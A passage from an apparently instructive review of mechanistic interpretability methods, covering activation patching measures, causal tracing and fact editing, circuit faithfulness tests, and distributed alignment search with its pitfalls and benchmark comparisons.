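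Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the model's whole output with that of the clean run:

KL = Σ *P*(clean) × log(*P*(clean) / *P*(patched))

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It registers any departure from the clean run, helpful or harmful, and so suits questions about the output in general. It also picks up changes that have nothing to do with the two names.

Accuracy and rank are poor measures for a first sweep. In the invented example, denoising turns a wrong answer into a right one and noising changes nothing, so accuracy would show effects of 100% and 0%. These measures are more useful at the end, for checking whether a proposed circuit gets the answer right. Computing an extra measure takes almost no compute compared with a forward pass, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise saving several for every patch, in a table with one row per experiment.

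The same idea applies to other outputs. For a model that scores text, *reward-lens* uses the change in the score. For longer outputs, the researcher can cut the text just before the decisive token. For example, Abdelsalam and colleagues put each computer-written code test into the prompt up to the expected value, then measured which of two values the model was more likely to produce.

### Choosing where to patch

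Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream at each layer and position, then patching MLP blocks and individual heads where there is an effect. Path patching, the finest version, lets a change reach only one chosen later component. Each patched location needs its own forward pass, so attribution patching, a quick gradient-based estimate, can help with the first sweep of a large model.

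A residual-stream patch carries everything earlier layers have written at that position. A patch at layer 10, for example, can show that the information has arrived by that layer, but not which component put it there. A patch on one head's output is more specific but has smaller effects.

Some studies patch several neighbouring layers together, which gives larger effects than patching them singly. In GPT-2 XL, using noise to corrupt the input and probability to measure the effect, Zhang and Nanda found that windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may do something jointly that none does alone, or the window may keep corrupted information from leaking back in. Either way, the result applies only to the window as a whole, so it is sensible to try single layers first.

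An experiment can also patch positions in groups. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) works with long model responses and patches all the question tokens together, then all the filler tokens, such as line breaks and punctuation, then both groups.

### Averaging and plotting

One pair of prompts can be misleading, so the researcher repeats the sweep over many pairs and averages each cell. Because position 10 may be a verb in one template and a name in another, it is better to label positions by role (first name, second name, repeated name, last token) or to average within a template, as Wang and colleagues did when computing average activations.

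Averaging the raw effects before dividing by the clean–corrupted gap is safer than dividing pair by pair, because a few pairs with tiny gaps can dominate the pairwise average. Zhang and Nanda found a similar problem with a published measure for arithmetic. It produced an extremely sharp peak because it divides by the corrupted run's probability of the right answer, which is usually tiny after a swap.

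Each average should be reported with an interval. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* resamples its source prompts 1,000 times and reports the range that holds 95% of the results. The two-standard-deviation rule for heads instead picks out heads that differ from the rest, and a few very strong heads can raise the threshold enough that the rule misses weaker ones.

The standard plot is a grid of layers against positions, coloured by effect. In a residual-stream grid, two bright areas are nearly guaranteed. If the prompts differ in one word, restoring that word's vector before the first layer fully restores the original output, and so does restoring the last token's vector after the final layer. The route between these two areas is more interesting. In their code prompts, Abdelsalam and colleagues found that it ran from the changed region in early layers, through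 a few intermediate tokens in the middle layers, to the end of the prompt in late layers.

Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, on models of up to 6 billion weights. In the code study, Abdelsalam and colleagues applied the earlier advice to four mostly newer models with 7 to 8 billion weights, but they did not set out to test it.

Several common errors leave recognisable marks on these plots:

| Error | What the plot looks like | What to do |
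| --- | --- | --- |
| The hook does not write its value | Every cell is exactly zero | Run the two checks on whole-run patches |
| The prompts have different lengths | Effects spread over all positions after the first mismatch | Print both prompts token by token |
| The model hardly does the task | Percentages far above 100 or below 0, and unstable between pairs | Plot the clean and corrupted scores first |
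| The patch damages the model | Many cells recover about half the difference | Plot the two answers separately |
| Probability is the only measure | A flat line with a sudden jump, and few harmful heads | Add logit difference |
| Accuracy or rank is the only measure | Steps, with no change between them | Use a continuous measure |
| The window covers many layers | A smooth, tall hump that shrinks with single layers | Report the single-layer plot too |
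| Noise has disrupted the model | Scattered effects, some with the wrong sign | Repeat with swapped words |

### Whether tracing shows where to edit a fact

A bright cell may suggest that the model stores the fact there. Meng and colleagues tested this idea with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the inserted answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary training of a single layer reached 99.6%, so ROME's success rate is weak evidence about where the model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues relied more on a harder test, in which ROME edits carried over to new phrasings without affecting other subjects.

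*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the tracing restored ten layers at once and did not single out any of them, whereas ROME edits only one.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, then compared the two methods on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, tracing each fact and editing it at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

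ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably lies between the last layer and the others, leaving little for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods, whose success varied more. Hase and colleagues also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or making the model answer a noisy prompt correctly, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

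Meng and colleagues had already conjectured in 2022 that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. That would explain why edits succeed at many layers, but not why they succeed well outside the middle. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute. They do not reject causal tracing, but think it answers a different question, namely where the model carries the information during a run. In their view, editing success is not evidence for or against that answer.

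*Weight Patching* (2026) also treats activation patching as a way to find where information takes effect during a run, and it looks for the source of that information by swapping weights between two models. Testing whether a particular layer stores a fact therefore requires a separate experiment on the weights.

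## Interactions between components and tests of whole circuits

Patching components one at a time can give a very important component a score near zero. Researchers therefore also patch components in groups, and they test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. But the circuit's score depends on the ablation method and the choice of prompts.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads copy the correct name, "Mary", to the output. Other heads copied the name instead, an effect that researchers call self-repair.

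Wang and colleagues then searched the damaged model for heads that affected the output directly, and named the eight strongest backup name movers. Four behaved much like ordinary name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two mostly followed "John". Wang and colleagues guess that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but they did not test this.

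### Splitting a patching effect in two

The invented head from the patching example showed a similar pattern, since denoising it recovered 60% but noising it lost only 10%. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly how the two results are related.

Write *Y*(prompt, head) for the logit difference when the model runs on one prompt and the head's output comes from the same prompt or the other one. The example has four values:

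- *Y*(clean, clean) = 3.5
- *Y*(corrupted, corrupted) = −3.5
- *Y*(corrupted, clean) = 0.7, the denoising run
- *Y*(clean, corrupted) = 2.8, the noising run

Denoising measures what the head's clean output adds while the rest of the model works from the corrupted prompt. This is the pure indirect effect (PIE):

PIE = *Y*(corrupted, clean) − *Y*(corrupted, corrupted) = 0.7 − (−3.5) = 4.2

Noising measures what the same output adds while the rest of the model works from the clean prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the natural indirect effect (NIE):

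NIE = *Y*(clean, clean) − *Y*(clean, corrupted) = 3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7

The change to the head is the same in both cases, so any difference between the two effects must come from the rest of the model. That difference is the interaction (INT):

INT = NIE − PIE = 0.7 − 4.2 = −3.5

Rearranging gives NIE = PIE + INT, or 0.7 = 4.2 − 3.5. The negative INT means that the head contributes less when the rest of the model also runs on the clean prompt, as it would if other heads were already supplying the answer. A positive INT would mean that the head needs the others to have its full effect. These names can mislead, because Judea Pearl's original definition uses "natural indirect effect" for the quantity called PIE here. The terms "denoising effect" and "noising effect" avoid this confusion.

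Interactions arise because the residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers combine it with what the component wrote. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ(head)ᵀ *H* δ(rest)

where δ(head) is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ(rest) is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and *H* is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the later computation curves. If the later layers simply added the two changes together, *H* would be zero and so would the interaction. Very similar prompts also tend to give small interactions, because both changes are small.

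### How much the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their noising effect and again by their denoising effect, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the heads are in the same order in both rankings, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
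| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 Small | 0.603 |
| Completing a later year | GPT-2 Small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The values for individual heads show how misleading one direction can be. These are averages over 1,000 pairs of indirect object prompts, with three unrelated names in the corrupted version:

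| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

Head 9.6 ranks 142nd of 144 under noising, which on its own would suggest that the head harms the task. Head 8.6 ranks first under noising but 133rd under denoising. Head 5.5 is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. Heads 5.5 and 8.6 pass on the information that a name has occurred twice. Restoring that information in a prompt with three unrelated names probably does little because neither "Mary" nor "John" is there for the name movers to copy. This fits Zhang and Nanda's earlier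 finding that denoising missed the S-inhibition heads when they replaced the first two names.

A search can miss components even when noising and denoising agree. With swapped names, the two rankings nearly match, but all four induction heads are missing from the noising ranking's top 26.

Interactions are also rare in some of the models used to check circuit-finding methods. Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer, so the model's correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 Tracr models and, in 99 of them, found no interaction for any component on any input they tested. A method can therefore do well on these models without being tested on the interactions it will have to handle in a trained model.

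### Ablating components together

Single-component effects do not have to add up. In the task of completing a later year, ablating the MLP block in layer 1 of GPT-2 Small lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each block partly makes up for the loss of the other, so testing them separately understates what they do together. (The sign is the reverse of the one for a single head. In a joint ablation, overlap between two components shows up as a positive number.)

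Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated whole groups of heads on the indirect object task, replacing their outputs with those from prompts with unrelated names:

| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating only the circuit in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. Whether these heads help with the task therefore depends on the state of the rest of the model.

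Joint ablation also suggests that not all backup heads act as spares for the name movers. A spare's effect should grow when the name movers are removed. Head 10.2's noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 switches from harming the task to helping it. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are removed. These three still have negative interactions with the whole model, so a negative interaction shows that a head overlaps with something in the model but doesn't identify what it overlaps with.

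### Path patching

Patching a head's output changes the input to everything after it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, follows the effect along one route, from a sender head to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the original prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run a second prompt, in their case one with three unrelated names, and save the sender's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the second prompt. Hold all other heads at their saved values and record what reaches the receiver.
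4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it compute normally. The change in logit difference is the effect along that route.

Holding the other heads fixed stops the change from reaching the receiver through them. The MLP blocks still recompute, so an effect that passes through an MLP counts as direct.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used the final logits as the receiver and found three name movers and two negative name movers. They then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four S-inhibition heads. Patching the paths from all four heads to those queries at once made the name movers attend more to "John", which supports the role claimed for the S-inhibition heads. With the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver, they found duplicate token heads and induction heads.

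This gives much more detail than a grid of single-head effects, but the search starts from an intact model. Wang and colleagues identified the backup name movers as a group only when they repeated the search's first step with the name movers ablated.

### Scoring a whole circuit

To measure faithfulness, a researcher runs the model on clean prompts and replaces the activations of every component outside the circuit. Those inside compute as usual from the inputs they now receive. The researcher then compares the logit difference with that of the intact model.

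Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This average keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name occurs twice. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, 87% of its original value. They did not ablate the MLP blocks. The model cannot do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first are ablated, so the circuit's 26 heads do not fully explain how the model does it.

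There are at least two ways to turn the result into a percentage. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the simpler one, which divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first subtract the score of an empty circuit, with everything ablated:

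faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 3.0 and the empty circuit −3.5. The first formula gives 3.0 / 3.5 = 86%, and the second gives 6.5 / 7 = 93%. Either can exceed 100%, for instance when the ablation removes heads that make the right answer less likely.

Faithfulness alone cannot detect a missing backup. If a model computes the answer by two separate routes, a circuit with only one of them will pass. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same set of heads *K* from the circuit *C* and from the full model *M*, then compares the average logit differences *F*:

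incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers was about as faithful as the full one, but removing whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. The full circuit passed the test when whole classes or random sets of heads were removed, but failed when an algorithm chose heads one by one to maximize the gap between the circuit and the model. The gap then reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

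### How the ablation method and the prompts change the result

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any faithfulness score:

- the size of the units, such as layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

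In a comparison of seven well-known studies, no two had made the same choices. In re-tests of published circuits, small changes in method often produced quite different scores.

Some of the differences arise because restoring a circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run is a different test from ablating everything outside the circuit in a clean run. A good circuit should give the right answer in both, but in the first test clean information can also travel between components along connections that the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues, for example, described a circuit of specific connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, which does not check the connections. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task that the circuit has to perform.

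The circuit that a search finds also depends on the prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) made 100 new datasets from each original one by drawing prompts at random with replacement (bootstrapping), and ran an automatic circuit search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. It was about 0.8 when the prompts were newly generated or paraphrased instead.

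Changing the settings of the search had an even larger effect in some cases. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the method returned circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the year task. The reported overlap of 0.086 means that the circuits shared only three connections. Each circuit failed to match the model's answer on about 20% of prompts, so there is little reason to prefer one for its accuracy.

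Some of this instability is weaker evidence against circuits than the rest. For the indirect object task in the same model, the search returned circuits of 3 to 12 connections that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits were so poor, the low overlap between them is little evidence about whether a good circuit would be stable.

Even a stable, faithful circuit may combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an equal mixture of two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. The faithfulness scores were:

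| Prompts used in the search | Addition | Objects in boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects in boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The last row does not show that the circuit contains two largely different mechanisms. The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as indirect object sentences with two or three people, and found that each variant's circuit worked on the other in only 43 pairs.

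### Whether a higher score means a better circuit

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it picks the right one. They started from reference circuits for four tasks in language models and ten in InterpBench, a collection of small models built to contain a known mechanism. From each reference circuit, they made alternatives of the same size by replacing anywhere from one part to 75% of its parts with parts from outside it.

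Each circuit received two scores. The first was faithfulness on 100 prompts, measured by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. The second, on 100 different prompts, was how often the circuit gave the model's own answer (or, in the year task, a valid later year). For this second score, Geng and colleagues always replaced outside activations with values from other prompts. They counted a misranking whenever the circuit with the higher faithfulness had the lower second score. The table gives the percentage of pairs of altered circuits that faithfulness misranked:

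| Task | Values from another prompt | Average values | Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Later year | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

The rate with values from another prompt was between 13.2% and 24.4% for circuits that four automatic search methods found in these language models.

Half of the errors counted in the first column lower the second score by one percentage point or less, which is about one prompt in a hundred, so many may be close to ties. Only 333 of 2,879 lower it by five points or more. Zero ablation causes much larger errors, with a median loss of about 14 points. In one InterpBench model, it misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the known mechanism and an altered circuit. In those cases, the circuit it ranked higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points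 less often on average, so a circuit can outscore the real mechanism while doing the task far worse.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced activations, which give the circuit inputs that it would not receive in the intact model. They took 100 misrankings that had persisted on new prompts and restored some of the intact model's activations outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases. They tried up to 50 random selections of activations per case and counted a success if any one selection worked on both sets of prompts. The result shows that activations outside a circuit can reverse a ranking, but 96% is a generous estimate of how often they are the main cause.

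The second score is also limited, because it too relies on an ablation and because, as Geng and colleagues note, a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism. The published circuits are also imperfect references. The one for Python documentation matched its model on only 34% of the new prompts, and some of the automatic methods did better on average.

### What to report

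For each component, a report should give the clean score, the corrupted score and the scores from both patching directions. Readers can then work out the interaction themselves without extra computation.

Researchers need to select which heads to ablate together, because 26 heads form 325 pairs and about 67 million subsets. It makes sense to choose groups with the same suspected role before seeing the results, and to report each joint effect beside the sum of the individual effects. For a complete circuit, it is useful to ablate the circuit alone, everything outside it, and both together. The faithfulness score should be reported with all six choices listed by Miller and colleagues and the score of the empty circuit. Repeating the measurement with a second replacement value shows how much the score depends on the value used.

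A confidence interval for an average effect doesn't show how much the effect varies between prompts, so the standard deviation should be reported with it. In the data from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts exceeded its average for 22 of the 26 heads, even though the averages were precise with 1,000 prompt pairs.

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating an automated circuit search on at least 100 bootstrapped datasets, and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling the circuit stable. A search that involves chance also needs several random seeds. Geng and colleagues used 30 per method and task. If faithfulness stays high across these repeats while overlap is low, the researcher can still claim that a circuit of that size is enough for the behaviour under that ablation, but has no good grounds for calling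 any one set of connections the mechanism.

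## Testing which variable a direction or subspace carries

Even a good circuit identifies only which components matter, not what their activations carry. For example, the Eiffel Tower vector might have held the landmark's city or only its identity. Interchange interventions can help distinguish such explanations. They make the same swap in the network and in a small causal model of the task, then compare the answers.

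### Swapping one variable

For adding three numbers, a simple causal model has one intermediate variable, *S*:

*S* = *a* + *b*

answer = *S* + *c*

The researcher changes the network's run on the base input. The source input supplies the new value of *S* and the activation thought to hold it. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the causal model predicts 12, which the toy adding network failed to output.

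One pair of inputs is rarely enough, because different variables can predict the same answer. The table keeps the base at (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, and shows the expected answer for four possible contents of the copied activation:

| Source | *a* + *b* | *a* alone | The finished total | Nothing that later layers use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| (2, 1, 8) | 6 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
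| (1, 6, 0) | 10 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

With the second source, a researcher cannot distinguish an activation that carries *a* + *b* from an unused one, and the third source leaves the same ambiguity for *a* alone. Joshi and colleagues give a similar example from language, where testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases in which one changes and the other does not.

Interchange accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the causal model agree:

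interchange accuracy = (swaps with matching answers) / (all swaps)

An accuracy figure means little without the score that guessing or an unused activation would get. Guessing scores 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task. In the table, an unused activation would score one in three for the *a* + *b* hypothesis, because swapping it never changes the answer and one of the three swaps should leave the answer unchanged.

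A causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if every possible intervention has the same effect in both. The abstraction is a simpler description of the network's computation that stays correct under intervention. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several algorithms can be causal abstractions of the same network.

### Learning which directions to swap

It is often hard to know which part of the network to copy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that checks whether two inputs are both true. Each input is 1 for true or 0 for false, and the network's two hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20°:

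*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. Suppose a researcher guesses that *h*₁ holds the first input. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping the first input should change the output to "true". But copying the source's *h*₁ of 0.60 into the base run gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

The guess fails because each hidden value mixes the two inputs. Rotating the hidden values back by 20° gives two new coordinates that equal the inputs. If the researcher swaps the first of these and then undoes the rotation, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, and the network answers "true" as predicted.

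Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation like this one from data:

1. Run the base and source inputs and save both activations at a chosen layer and token.
2. Multiply each activation by a rotation matrix *R*.
3. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Undo the rotation and let the network finish.
5. Compare the network's output with the causal model's answer, and adjust *R* by gradient descent to bring them closer.

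When *k* is 1, steps 2 to 4 amount to

*h* ← *h*(base) + (*v* · *h*(source) − *v* · *h*(base))*v*

where *v* is a direction of length one. This is the steering formula that sets a measurement to a chosen value, with the value taken from another run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) accordingly describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

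Training changes only *R*, while the network and the causal model stay frozen. Each training example is a base input, one or more source inputs, and the answer the causal model gives after the swap. The researcher still has to choose the layer, the token and *k*, although Boundless DAS, a later version described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to swap.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They proposed a causal model that first checks each pair separately. In the first of the network's three 16-neuron layers, DAS reached 100% interchange accuracy for this model, while the best groups of whole neurons found by brute-force search reached 60%. A rival causal model, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed close to the 50% expected from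 guessing.

The second experiment shows that a subspace can score 100% for a variable without representing that variable directly. Geiger and colleagues used a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as when "taxi" in the first becomes "car" in the second. DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, with 100% accuracy. But a second rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity. The subspace apparently held both identities, and later layers could compute the relation from them. In the network that compares pairs, the same attempt to split the subspace gave 51%, so that subspace seems to be better described as holding the relation itself.

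### What to hold out

Geiger and colleagues report accuracy on the training data, taking the best of three runs. This result shows that a suitable rotation exists for those examples, but a researcher would need to test new examples to claim more.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides a stricter design, with a set of tasks and models for comparing methods. Each task has one set of examples for training and another for tuning choices such as the layer or the number of dimensions. Final scores come from separate test data, part of which is private, and researchers must submit their alignments to be scored on the private part. For the indirect object task, the private sentences use names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test data. Otherwise, a rotation could succeed on new sentences by relying on something specific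 to familiar names.

The same search is also worth running on a network with random weights. When Geiger and colleagues did this, DAS stayed at chance in small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They took the experiment as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviours from random structure. The wide-layer results are weaker support for this, because DAS did gain some control over a network that could not do the task. The random network should therefore be as wide as the one under study.

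### Success through a dormant pathway

Held-out data cannot catch every false alignment. Consider again the toy adding network from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, which stores *a* + *b* but never uses it. Suppose it also has a fourth internal value that is always 0 on ordinary inputs and that would count double in the answer if it ever changed:

| Internal value | Weight in the answer | Base (1, 2, 3) | Source (4, 5, 6) | Base after the swap |
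| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* + *b* | 0 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 1 | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| *c* | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Always 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Answer | | 6 | 15 | 12 |

The swap in the last column uses a single direction that points equally along the first and fourth values. The source's first value is 6 higher than the base's, and the swap adds half of this difference, 3, to each of the two values. The answer rises by 2 × 3, from 6 to 12, as the causal model with *S* = *a* + *b* predicts.

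The same happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction has 100% interchange accuracy on any test set. But the answer stays at 6 if we copy only the first value, only the fourth, or both in full. The first value supplies the information but has no effect on the answer, while the fourth can affect the answer but normally carries no information.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and say that the swap activates a "dormant parallel pathway". DAS is vulnerable to it because training rewards the right output regardless of which pathway produces it. They also found that, in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, patching one direction inside an MLP layer significantly changed the model's probabilities through a normally dormant pathway outside the known circuit. Patching the whole layer had no such effect.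 A 2024 version of the paper, with Geiger as a co-author, extends the argument to fact editing.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, so researchers searching for illusions may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the cases seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

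The two sides disagree more about the word "illusion" than about practice. Makelov and colleagues set out to find what further evidence subspace patching needs, not to reject it. The reply gives a good reason not to discard a direction merely because part of it doesn't affect later layers. But the adding network shows that a perfect score can mislead researchers about how a network normally works, so they should examine what the direction is made of.

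A useful check is to split the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't. If the first part hardly changes across ordinary inputs, as with the fourth value above, the swap probably works through a dormant pathway. Patching the whole component is another quick check. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the component has almost none, the alignment needs further examination. Changing the fourth value from 0 to 3 also takes the network outside its normal range of activations, a problem that affects steering too.

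### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are fairly mild:

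- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.

A sufficiently flexible map can then act much like a lookup table. The activations contain enough information to identify the base and source inputs, so the map can send each combination to an activation that produces the required answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

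They also tested this in practice on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights, using the indirect object identification task and an algorithm with a single variable for the order of the names. They replaced the rotation with a trained reversible neural network, which transformed the middle layer's activations before the swap and undid the transformation afterwards. This gave 100% interchange accuracy even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

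The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage of training. The linear maps' scores rose roughly as the model improved, and came close to 100% only when it was fully trained. Interchange accuracy with the flexible map therefore cannot be evidence of anything the model learned in training.

Restricting the map to rotations avoids the theorem, but it assumes that the model stores the variable in a linear subspace. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though clearly non-linear ones had been found in small recurrent networks. This gives the assumption some support, but most studies look only for linear representations and would tend to miss others. Sutter and colleagues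 also found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves.

Testing on new inputs is a second restriction. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy was low. High accuracy on new inputs is therefore good evidence that a map is not a lookup table, although this test would not expose a dormant pathway like the one in the adding network.

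Researchers can also borrow controls from earlier work on probes, such as measuring how well the map can memorise arbitrary labels, or reporting accuracy for maps of increasing complexity. None of these controls establishes how much flexibility is too much. Sutter and colleagues think researchers have to decide that case by case, and suggest linear maps where there is reason to expect linear representations. At a minimum, it seems reasonable to use a linear map, test it on new names or values, and include an untrained network as a control.

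### How the methods compare on a benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four other ways of choosing what to swap. The simplest copies the whole vector. The other three each learn a mask that selects some of the vector's entries, its principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or its sparse autoencoder features. The researchers left out examples that the model got wrong before any swap.

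The tasks use several kinds of variable. In one task, the language model is told that a box is brown and has to choose the letter beside "brown" from four options. The causal model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. If the source has its right answer in a different position and uses different letters, putting the source's position into the base should give the base's letter at that position, while putting in the source's answer should give the source's letter.

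In an addition task, the variable is the carried 1. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so copying the carry value from the second into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. A third task asks about a city's country, continent or language. Half of its base prompts ask about the attribute being swapped and half ask about a different one, so a method also has to leave the other attributes unchanged.

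The table gives interchange accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable and model | Whole vector | Selected entries | Selected autoencoder features | DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 8B | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| City's continent, Llama-3.1 8B | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
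| City's country, Llama-3.1 8B | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
| Carried 1, Llama-3.1 8B | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |
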